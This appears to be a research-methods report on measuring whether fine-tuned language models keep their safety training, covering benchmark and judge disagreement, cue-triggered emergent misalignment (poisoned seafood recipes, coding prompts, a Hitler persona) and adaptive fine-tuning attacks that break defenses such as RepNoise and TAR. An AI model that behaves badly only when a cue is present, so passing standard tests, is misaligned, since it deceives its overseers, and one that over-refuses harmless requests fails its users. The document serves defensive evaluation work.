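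Other models and tasks show similar gaps. GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on the same math problems with safety instructions in every prompt, had an ASR of 0.19% on AdvBench and 27% on DirectHarm4. ASR can also rise on one set and fall on another. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on medical conversations, its ASR rose from 0% to 1.15% on AdvBench and fell from 4.5% to 3.05% on DirectHarm4, although both changes are small. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* likewise found that harmless fine-tuning can appear to damage or improve safety, depending on the benchmark and the judge.

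DirectHarm4 is good at detecting damage but poor at estimating how common it is, because Lyu and colleagues looked through about ten categories of harmful request and kept the four that drew harmful answers most easily: malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. If the ASR was 11% on these four categories and 1% on the other six, the average over all ten would be 5%.

An evaluator needs a sensitive prompt set to show whether safety has declined and a broad one to show how much. At least one should come from a different source than the safety data. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a defense paper, tests on AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench and keeps all three out of training. This is much better than testing on AdvBench alone, though JailbreakBench overlaps with AdvBench.

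As in the leave-out test, the evaluator can look for categories that the undefended model handles badly. Picking individual prompts because the undefended model failed them is riskier. Some of those failures happened by chance, so a second undefended run would fail on fewer of those prompts, and a useless defense would appear to help. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose whole categories and then measure the undefended ASR again with new training runs.

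### How closely benchmarks agree

Hossain and colleagues measured how closely different safety scores move together when someone attacks a model. They ran each of eight attacks on six models and recorded the change in each score. They compared these changes using Spearman correlations, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the 48 results in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

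| Benchmark compared with StrongREJECT | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Answers to 100 harmful requests | 0.71 |
| SafetyGap | Help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks | 0.66 |
| Policy-Eval | Violations of Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, on a graded scale | 0.54 |

These correlations are positive but not very high. If the changes roughly follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.71 would put a random pair of results in the same order about 76% of the time. A correlation of 0.54 lowers this to 69%, and guessing would give 50%. So StrongREJECT and Policy-Eval would give opposite answers about which of two attacks did more damage in almost a third of comparisons.

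Hossain and colleagues cite the correlations to support reporting only StrongREJECT in their main results. That seems reasonable for their central claim, that every model they tested can be broken, because the damage was so large. It is less reasonable for a paper that ranks defenses a few points apart. The 48 results also range from mild to severe attacks, which tends to raise a correlation, so the rankings would probably agree less among defenses of similar strength.

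Benchmarks disagree partly because their prompts differ and partly because each has its own way of scoring replies. To separate the two causes, an evaluator can score the replies to every prompt set with the same judge.

### Models that fail only when a cue is present

Several standard prompt sets can all miss the same failure if none of them resembles the harmful part of the fine-tuning data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models with emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also tends to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Other researchers had proposed countering this by diluting the bad data with harmless data, or by training on harmless data afterwards. Both methods seemed to work on the usual test, a set of eight open-ended questions such as "How do I make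 a quick buck?"

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The researchers then asked the models each of the eight questions, both in its ordinary form and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

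With 20% poisonous recipes in its training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for ways to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and 1.4% of requests to pick guests for a seafood dinner party. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions, and it did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions as well.

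The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which look nothing like code. The cue was a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, while the questions stayed the same.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
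| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions alone, a GPT-4o model trained on data that was 90% insecure code would have looked almost perfectly aligned. With the cue, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the misalignment rate by less than 3 percentage points.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000, misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test. With the coding prompt, the rate was only 0.41%, or about one answer in 250, but this was about ten times the rate without it, and the failures were concentrated in two of the eight questions. In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o models trained on insecure code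 gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt suggested coding.

Dubiński and colleagues say that the interventions often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts, also lower its rate when a cue is present, and may be worth using. But a clean result on a standard test doesn't prove that the misalignment is gone.

All of this is indirect evidence about safety retention, because the eight questions test a model's values and judgment, not whether it refuses harmful requests, and the harmless data contained ordinary helpful answers rather than the refusals in a safety mix. But refusals have shown the same pattern in GSM-Danger and in the 2023 experiment with "magic words". Dubiński and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a realistic training pipeline. In that study, safety training on chat prompts removed misbehavior from chat tests, but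 up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Building matched prompt pairs

The fish experiment suggests a practical test, which is to ask for the same thing twice and change only the cue.

1. **List what is distinctive about the fine-tuning data.** This includes its topics, system prompt, answer format and stock phrases. A provider can read these off the customer's file. An outside evaluator without the file can only guess, and Dubiński and colleagues think a correct guess is unlikely.
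2. **Write each harmful request in three versions.** One is plain, one adds the cue, and one adds neutral material of about the same length. For a model trained on insurance letters, the cue might be a claim form around the request and the neutral material a form about gardening. The neutral version shows whether any extra text would have had the same effect.
3. **Keep the request itself constant.** This is harder than it sounds. One of the fish pairs turns a question about ruling the world into one about ruling "all fish and the world's oceans", which asks for something different. A second person should confirm that a harmful answer to one version would be equally harmful for the others.
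4. **Run all versions on the original, undefended and defended models.** If the original model also fails more often with the cue, the cue is acting as an ordinary jailbreak.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data in which the prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions had a similar classroom framing. The rate was near zero for control models trained on secure code and tested with the same framing, so the framing alone did not cause the failures. GPT-4o showed no clear effect, which is a reason to test each model separately.

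Here are invented results for 200 requests:

| Model | Plain | Neutral material | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned, no defense | 40% | 42% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned, with defense | 3% | 4% | 21% |

The defense prevented 97% of the loss on plain requests but only 68% on requests with the cue, and the defended model still fails on a fifth of the cued requests. Comparing only the reductions in ASR would hide this difference, because they are similar, at 37 points on plain requests and 39 with the cue. The neutral version rules out prompt length as the explanation for the difference.

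Pairing also makes the margin of error easy to calculate, because only the requests whose outcome changes with the cue matter. Suppose that, out of 200 requests, the defended model fails on 38 only when the cue is present and on 2 only when it is absent. The difference is 36 out of 200, or 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

Testing with one cue isn't enough, because the cues that bring back a trained behavior can be surprising. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography. They began every example with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, to give the model an innocent explanation for the odd answers. When tested without the instruction, most of these models never or almost never identified as Hitler, while models trained without it did so in 31% of answers. With the instruction,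 the rate was close to 100%. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. A sensible test therefore includes cues that share words with the training data but have a different or opposite meaning.

### How judges mislead

ASR depends as much on the judge as on the prompts. The crudest judge just searches for refusal phrases like "I cannot". It counts any reply without one as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless, vague or nonsense. In one test in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 94% of replies contained no refusal phrase, but a language-model judge gave the replies an average harmfulness score of only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 5.

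Searching for harmful words can be worse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) gave each reply ten points for each distinct word it contained from a list of harm-related terms. The paper acknowledges that this score failed, because a polite refusal containing "address", "harmful" and "illegal" gets 30 points, while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words gets zero. In the experiment, harmful fine-tuning cut refusals from 100% to between 20% and 50%. Because the refusals had contained many of the listed words, the harm score fell for two of the three defenses and stayed the same for the other.

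Firm refusals and safe content need separate measurements because the two can rank methods differently. In the same work, Akram and colleagues compared Booster with a combination of Booster and Vaccine. After the attack, the Booster model refused 50% of the harmful prompts and the combined model refused 20%. But the combined model's replies had a better average score on OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.315 compared with 0.401 for Booster, where lower is safer.

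The experiment is too small to show that either defense is better. It used ten prompts, and the difference in refusals is five replies against two. A second run of the combined method produced four refusals. But the distinction between using a stock refusal phrase and declining still matters, because a model can decline without the phrase, for example by giving safe advice, or apologize and then provide the harmful instructions anyway.

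Judges that grade on a scale avoid some of these problems, but computing ASR from their grades still requires a cutoff. Lyu and colleagues count only replies with the top grade of 5 as successful attacks, while *DataShield* (2026) counts grades 4 and 5. If 10% of replies get a 5 and another 15% get a 4, ASR is 10% under the first rule and 25% under the second. Zloczower and colleagues report the average score instead, which needs no cutoff.

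A judge trained on the same collection as the test prompts, such as the BeaverTails moderation model BeaverDam-7B, could make a defense look better than it is. If the attack data also comes from BeaverTails, the undefended model will tend to answer in the style the judge was trained on. A defense may change that style as well as the harmfulness of the answers, and the judge could then miss more of the defended model's harmful replies. No experiment described here measures the size of this effect.

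This dependence is easy to break. Zloczower and colleagues kept the BeaverTails questions but scored the replies with a judge from StrongREJECT. *Token Buncher* (2025) kept BeaverDam-7B, added Llama-3.1-70B as a second judge, and took its prompts from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, explicitly to reduce overfitting in the evaluation.

### Nonsense that counts as safe

Most harmfulness scores have no category for a broken model. If fine-tuning leaves a model repeating the same word, a harmfulness judge will usually rate its outputs harmless, and the attack success rate (ASR) will be close to zero.

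Some defenses break the model on purpose. *CTRAP* (2025) tries to make a model collapse into nonsense when someone keeps fine-tuning it on harmful data, and its low harmfulness scores come partly from that collapse. This is a legitimate success against an attacker who holds the weights, because the attacker ends up with a useless model. But it isn't safety retention in the ordinary sense, which requires the model to understand a harmful request and refuse it. A customer whose own data triggered the collapse would have no working product.

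Weak models can look safe for a similar reason. In TamperBench, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3's base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion version. The two refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%, but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. Hossain and colleagues could see this because their judge scores refusal, specificity and convincingness separately.

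The simplest remedy is to count three outcomes instead of two. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) counts refusals, harmful answers and ambiguous replies. A model that produces only gibberish is then 100% ambiguous, whereas it would count as perfectly safe under an ordinary ASR. The paper fine-tuned several models that screen other models' inputs and outputs. One of them, Granite Guardian, refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning on harmless data and none afterwards.

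Nonsense replies are a particular risk after training on tasks with very short answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* found that models trained to answer yes or no, or to choose an option, can lose some of their ability to write coherent text. It recommends always measuring the replies' perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a language model. Very high perplexity suggests gibberish, but endless repetition can have low perplexity, so someone should still read some of the replies. The paper also suggests rewriting safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task, so the model can answer in the way it has learned.

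### A second judge and a human check

Developers usually test a judge against human ratings before releasing it, but the result may not hold for replies from a new model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human labels and found that their reliability changed with the attack, the model that wrote the reply and the category of harm. A retention study compares replies from the original, undefended and defended versions of a model, so the judge's reliability may differ between them.

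Adding a second judge from a different developer costs little and shows whether the result depends on the first. *DataShield*, for example, repeats its GPT-4o evaluation with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second judge should be as independent as possible. TamperBench has two StrongREJECT judges, GPT-4o-mini with written grading instructions and a smaller model trained to reproduce scores of that kind. Although their methods are related and they mostly agree, they differ on a defense called CRL. After malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 with or without CRL under GPT-4o-mini, which indicates no benefit. Under the smaller judge, it scored 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without, which indicates a modest benefit.

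Two judges can also make the same mistake, so people need to read a sample of replies, including some that both judges labeled safe. Suppose a defended model gives 1,000 replies. Both judges label 70 harmful and 850 safe, and they disagree about 80. Human raters read all 80 disputed replies and find 30 harmful. They also read 100 random replies from the 850 and find 4 harmful, which suggests that about 34 of the 850 are harmful.

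estimated ASR = (70 + 30 + 34) ÷ 1,000 = 13.4%

Reading only the disputed replies would have given 10%. The estimate of 34 is rough, because the count of 4 out of 100 could easily have been 2 or 7. Raters should also check some of the 70 "harmful" replies.

The raters need a sample of replies from each version of the model, because the judge's error rates can differ between versions. They shouldn't know which version wrote a reply. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the undefended model's harmful replies but only 50% of the defended model's, and wrongly flags 5% of safe replies from both. If the defended model's true ASR is 20%, the measured ASR will be 14%. Correcting that figure with the undefended model's error rates gives about 11%, roughly half the true value.

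### Capability and harmless requests

A harmfulness score can also be misleading when an attack damages the model. Hossain and colleagues searched for the attack settings that maximized the StrongREJECT score alone. With full fine-tuning, the resulting attack lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. The attacked model complied with harmful requests, but had lost so much ability that its help would probably have been of little use. For their main results, they therefore kept only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its original value.

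An evaluator also cannot infer capability from a safety score. Across the 48 combinations of model and attack, the correlation between changes in MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT scores was only −0.39.

Defenses can cause as much damage as attacks. The published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Part of the drop was due to format, because the TAR model didn't give an answer letter in 22% of its replies. A more flexible grader raised its score to only 24%. T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, reduced Llama models' scores from about 40% to about 8%. Its original evaluation measured accuracy on the user's task after fine-tuning, which would not have revealed this damage.

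A drop in capability may come from the training data instead of the defense. CTRL, a method that rewrites training examples, also left Llama-3-8B-Instruct at about 8%. When Hossain and colleagues trained on the same mixture of datasets without the rewriting, the model scored 3%. An evaluator who finds a large drop should train on the same data without the defense before blaming the defense.

At least one capability test should require written answers, because a multiple-choice test can miss a model's inability to write. Zloczower and colleagues, for example, score multiple-choice questions by checking which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, so the model never has to produce a sentence. Still, when scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, fell by at least 10% in TamperBench, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests usually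 fell by at least that much.

A defended model can keep its knowledge and still refuse too much, as Mistral did after plain replay. When Hossain and colleagues gave the T-Vaccine model MMLU-Pro questions without worked examples, it refused to answer many of the questions. XSTest checks for over-refusal directly, using harmless prompts that sound unsafe.

The matched pairs also need harmless counterparts. If a provider repairs a failure on insurance letters by adding refusals in that format, the model may learn to refuse insurance letters, including harmless ones. The evaluator should therefore test ordinary requests with and without the same claim form and compare refusal rates. A defense that lowers ASR to 2% on harmful requests in the form but makes the model refuse 30% of genuine claims leaves the model unsuitable for the customer's job.

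## Testing against an attacker who adapts to the defense

Better prompts and judges make the evaluation of a fine-tuned model more accurate, but only for the model the evaluator trained. In many papers, that model comes from a single fine-tuning recipe. The recipe is also a benchmark, because developers test successive versions of a defense against it and keep the one that does best.

If the threat model includes someone who chooses the attack, the measured quantity and the claimed one are different:

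- measured = ASR after the attack *a* that the paper ran
- claimed = the highest ASR after any attack in the set *A* that the threat model allows

The strongest possible attack succeeds at least as often as the attacks in a benchmark, and development that lowers only the benchmark success rate can widen the gap. Running more randomly chosen attacks doesn't help much, because random sampling is unlikely to find the strongest one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who looks for it may find it quickly.

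### The attacker chooses last

Researchers learned this lesson from adversarial examples, inputs (usually images) altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The usual attack uses the gradient, the slope of the classifier's error, to find which tiny change to the pixels would increase the error most, then makes that change and repeats. For years, researchers proposed defenses and tested them with standard attacks of this kind.

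*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of them made the gradient missing, random or unusable, so the standard attacks failed even though images that would fool the classifier still existed. New attacks that worked around this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits that each defense's paper had set for the attacker.

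The attacker has an advantage because the defender commits to a method first, and the attacker can study it before choosing what to do. The attacker also needs only one success, so the defender has to show that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues consider it inadequate to run existing attacks at their default settings, because researchers developed those attacks against older defenses. They also want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a principle that security engineers have followed since the nineteenth century. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.

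Developers who test their defenses with adaptive attacks can still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose developers had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated.

Still, some defenses pass. One of the nine from 2018, adversarial training, teaches a classifier to label altered images correctly. The classifier got 47% of the attacked images right, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the developers' claims. The developers had already run the checks that reveal a damaged gradient.

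### The same attacks, run again

In 2025, the durability study by Qi and colleagues, including Carlini, applied this kind of scrutiny to two fine-tuning defenses, chosen partly because their developers had stated clearly what they were defending against.

RepNoise trains a model to make its internal representations of harmful requests close to random noise. Its developers reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

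TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, with the aim of making such attacks fail. The version under study was meant to keep Llama-3-8B-Instruct from recovering knowledge relevant to biological weapons. On the multiple-choice test used, a low score means that the defense is working. The ordinary model scored about 71% and the protected one about 25%, which is what guessing among the four options would give.

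Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks on the developers' released models, using the developers' code, data and settings, but ran each attack five times with different random seeds. RepNoise's code had always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Once they shuffled the order, at two of the three learning rates tested, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

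A later evaluation repeated three attacks on TAR. TAR's developers had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third brought the score back to about 45%. In the later evaluation, each attack exceeded 60% in the best of its five runs.

The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported genuine results. But each figure came from a single run, results vary widely between runs, and an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, one run will miss the problem 70% of the time, and five runs will miss it 17% of the time. Even if an attack fails five times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

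Qi and colleagues then changed other details of the evaluation.

| Change | Result for RepNoise | Result for TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used training code in place of the developers' own | Protected model as harmful as the unprotected one | Attacks generally more reliable |
| Slightly different training schedule | Not reported | An attack that had sometimes failed now worked consistently |
| Different prompt template, with no fine-tuning at all | Not reported | Score above 45%, on the first released version only |
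| Fine-tuning on data without the harmful content | Harmful answers largely returned | Restricted knowledge largely returned |

The schedule matters because TAR made training unstable in the first few steps of the original attacks, and the resulting updates seem to have damaged the model instead of teaching it anything. The new schedule avoided this instability without needing more computing power. Much like the image defenses, TAR made a standard attack malfunction but didn't remove what the attacker wanted. The last row of the table is further evidence of this. The training data in that attack didn't contain the restricted knowledge and couldn't have taught it, so the model must have kept most of it.

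TAR's developers discovered that biology text had slipped into the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They removed it for the second version, and changing the template no longer raised the score. But the new version often answered questions like "What is microbiology?" with gibberish, and it solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary model. The protection also weakened the model's general refusals, raising the share of HEx-PHI requests it fully complied with from 4.3% to 18.8%.

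The re-evaluation also found that about 75% of the questions in RepNoise's test set appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. Qi and colleagues built new sets with no overlap, and after the attack the models with and without RepNoise were still about equally harmful, so removing the overlap did not make the defense effective. They ran this check only with the standard training code, so it doesn't show how much the overlap had inflated the original results.

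Two defenses are too few to show how common such failures are, but the evaluators found them in both cases without a clever attack.

### What each defense assumes about the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues asked in 2026 what happens if the attacker only trains for longer. They first surveyed fifteen defenses that developers can apply before releasing a model's weights, and grouped them by the objective each one optimizes. All fifteen start from ordinary safety training, which rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones well, but they differ in what they add to it.

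| Type of objective | What it adds | The attacker it allows for | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Keeps the model safe under small disturbances to its weights or activations | Moves the model only a short way | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | Scrambles the model's representations of harmful content | Has to work with the representations present at release | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
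| Look-ahead | Simulates an attack and penalizes its result | Trains for about as long as the simulation | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | Ties progress on harmful data to a loss of general ability | Doesn't undo the tie | SEAM, SDD |

The first type has the clearest formula. Write θ for the model's weights and L(θ) for the ordinary safety-training error. The developer minimizes

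max L(θ + δ), over all disturbances δ in a set Δ

plus a term that preserves general ability. The model should then stay safe anywhere within Δ. But Δ has a limited size, and fine-tuning accumulates. If one training step can move the weights a distance *s* and the protected region has radius *r*, the attacker may be outside it after *r* ÷ *s* steps. Nothing in the released weights stops the training there.

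Look-ahead defenses minimize

L(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

where θ′ stands for the weights after the simulated attack, R is a penalty on whatever the developer wants to prevent, and λ sets its strength. Booster simulates a single harmful step and penalizes the progress it makes. CTRAP also simulates one step, but trains the resulting model to fail at ordinary conversation. A real attack can last thousands of steps, and the objective has no direct control over what happens after the first.

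Information removal and coupling have a similar weakness. RepNoise disrupts the representations the model has at release, but further training can build new ones. SEAM arranges the weights so that a training step toward harmful answers also makes ordinary answers worse. That relationship holds near the released weights and may change as training moves the weights.

This argument shows only that the guarantee is limited to the region the model's developers trained for. The model could stay safe well beyond that region, so finding out whether it does requires an experiment.

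### Seventy-two longer runs

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They fine-tuned every protected model on the same harmful examples from BeaverTails at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through the data. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run. They also attacked each unprotected model the same way. They measured harmfulness as the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that the attack had not used.

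All 72 protected models were more harmful at the end than at release. The increases ranged from 0.02 to 0.52 and averaged 0.37.

The count of 72 out of 72 sounds more decisive than it is. Most of these models started near zero, where the score has little room to fall, and an increase of 0.02 would hardly matter to anyone. A better measure is how much protection remains:

remaining protection = harmfulness of the unprotected model after the attack − harmfulness of the protected model after the same attack

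On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the unprotected model finished with a harmfulness score of 0.528, and the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527. The defenses therefore lowered the score by at most 0.013, which is almost no protection. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point in training as in the unprotected model. Many of the defenses failed well before the longest training times tested.

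Harmfulness again has to be judged together with ability. Vaccine failed most clearly, on Llama-2. At the highest learning rate, the model's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests improved from 45% to 54%. With CTRAP, Zephyr ended at a harmfulness of 0.521, but its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. VAA did better on Qwen3. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, and accuracy dropped from 46% to 26%, so the attacker got a model that was only moderately harmful and not much use for other tasks.

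The one real exception is VAA on Zephyr. VAA finds the safety examples that a model forgets most easily under harmful fine-tuning and gives them extra weight during safety training. With it, Zephyr's harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. But even before the attack, the protected model scored 42.5% on the ability tests, over a third lower than ordinary Zephyr's 66.4%. After the attack at the highest learning rate, it scored 37.8%. The resistance may be real, or it may partly reflect a model that has trouble learning or writing anything, including harmful answers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and Zloczower and colleagues say that a still longer attack might succeed.

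Each run used one seed, and the three learning rates are different attacks, not repeats of one, so small differences between defenses mean little. The attack data and the test prompts came from the same collection. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove weapons knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues had to adapt it to general harmfulness, so its results may not represent the original method fairly. They tested no information-removal defense, but the RepNoise results provide some evidence about that kind of defense.

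### TamperBench's search for damaging settings

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to vary many things at once, not just the length of the run. Its main experiment covers 21 open models and nine attacks. Two attacks fine-tune on harmless text, as a well-meaning user might. Six fine-tune on harmful material, including one in French and three that add jailbreak-style framing. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and interferes with the model's internal representations while it answers.

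Hossain and colleagues used a program to search for the best settings for eight fine-tuning attacks on each model. The program tried 40 combinations of settings per attack, using earlier results to choose the next, for a total of 320 fine-tuning runs per model. Searching settings for the ninth attack would have taken too much compute, so they ran it at fixed settings. They reported the most harmful of the runs that stayed within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy.

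None of the 21 models withstood the attacks, and the most damaging one raised every model's StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. A jailbreak-style attack was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as damaging, at 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an evaluator with limited computing power loses little by starting there. Size gave no protection in a smaller trial, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that raised the 8-billion version to 0.83.

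The program selected each attack using the same score that Hossain and colleagues report, so the attack results also have selection bias. This bias should be small relative to such high scores, and it affects both protected and unprotected models.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the inventors of a defense had trained and published. The CRL version reached 0.87 in the worst case, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model. The TAR version did better, at 0.12 below the ordinary model. After malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. TAR partly succeeded, but it had already cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half.

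In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses themselves to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD all stayed within 0.04 of the unprotected average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. But Booster had looked effective when they checked their implementation with a single LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B, lowering the score from 0.18 to 0.03. This is consistent with overfitting to a fixed attack, though the difference in models could also explain it. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

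TamperBench searches the settings of known attacks but doesn't design new ones based on how a particular defense works, which Tramèr and colleagues consider essential. A defense that fails in TamperBench has therefore failed against attacks that weren't designed for it, and one that passes still needs to be tested by someone who understands how it works. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models protected against fine-tuning can also fail under simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

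### Did the defenses get a fair chance?

An inventor of one of the seven defenses could object that the attacker got 40 tries per attack and the defender got one. Hossain and colleagues used the published settings except in a few cases, such as SDD, where the original learning rate had little effect.

The objection doesn't apply to the five published models, because the inventors of the defenses trained those models themselves. It has some merit for the other experiment, because nobody has tuned the defenses against the full-strength attack. The continued-training study partly answers it, since Zloczower and colleagues tuned four of their six defenses, and three of those four did not hold up on any model.

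How much the objection matters depends on the conclusion drawn. A company that follows the published recipe and releases the weights will face attackers who get as many tries as they like, so testing a fixed defense against many attacks is realistic. For that company, the results are strong evidence against relying on these defenses. They are much weaker evidence that no version of Booster or CRL could work. Showing that would require searching over the defense's settings and running a new search for attacks at each one, which would take a huge amount of compute. Testing 20 settings with TamperBench's 320 attack runs each would take 6,400 runs for a single defense on a single model.

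### When the attacker never holds the weights

Many methods in this field, such as a safety mix, DER or SafeLoRA, aren't claimed to protect models with open weights. A method meant for harmless fine-tuning, or for a service that the provider controls, arguably doesn't need to withstand an attacker who has downloaded the model.

The security literature largely supports this reply. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the limits the defense's designers stated. An attack outside those limits can still be informative, but it doesn't refute the designers' claim. Qi and colleagues also describe protection against harmless fine-tuning as worthwhile progress, provided that developers claim no more than that.

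In TamperBench, for example, GPT-4o-mini's scores showed no benefit from CRL for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against malicious attacks. But after the two attacks that used harmless text, the model's average score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without. This is one model, but a company worried only about accidental loss of safety might reasonably want that reduction, and would miss it if it judged CRL by the malicious attacks alone.

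The reply works only for limits that someone can enforce. A provider that runs the training can cap the number of steps, but it can't assume a cap on harmful data, because its filters may not recognize the data as harmful, as the "obedient agent" examples from 2023 showed. A provider could keep the prompts in its safety mix secret, since it can replace them after a leak, but it should assume that customers know it uses a safety mix.

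Customers of a service can also adapt within its limits. A malicious customer can upload a dataset, test the resulting model, and then upload a more effective dataset. An evaluation of a service should therefore hold the training procedure fixed and search over datasets. Safety can also be lost without anyone trying to remove it, because customers' tasks vary so much that some will involve a bad combination by chance.

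A defense that resists harmful training data can still fail on harmless data. RepNoise was designed to withstand attackers, but training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples largely undid it. Researchers had picked those examples because the model's internal representations of them resembled those of harmful examples, so a typical customer's data would probably do less damage.

### An order for the tests

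The tests that need the fewest runs have exposed serious failures, so it makes sense to start with them. The run counts below are for one defense on one model.

1. **Write down the claim.** Name the attacker, the largest training budget, the allowed loss of ability and the result that would count as a failure. This costs nothing and prevents arguments later.
2. **Vary the test without any new training.** Put the prompts to the existing models with another template, read full answers instead of only the first word, and add a second judge. This step alone would have caught the problem in TAR's first version.
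3. **Repeat the original attack with five seeds**, on both the protected and the unprotected model. This takes ten runs. Check that the runs really differ, because Qi and colleagues found that TAR's code could leave the examples in a fixed order even with shuffling switched on.
4. **Switch to widely used training code.** This takes another ten runs, and it guards against a bug that weakens the attack.
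5. **Train for longer**, up to the budget in the claim, and measure harmfulness and ability along the way. One long run per model gives the whole curve, although a promising result needs more seeds.
6. **Change the data.** Use several harmless tasks and, if the claim covers attackers, harmful examples from a collection that played no part in building the defense.
7. **Search over settings.** At TamperBench's 40 tries per attack, this takes 80 runs for each attack on the two models. Plain harmful fine-tuning is a good place to start.
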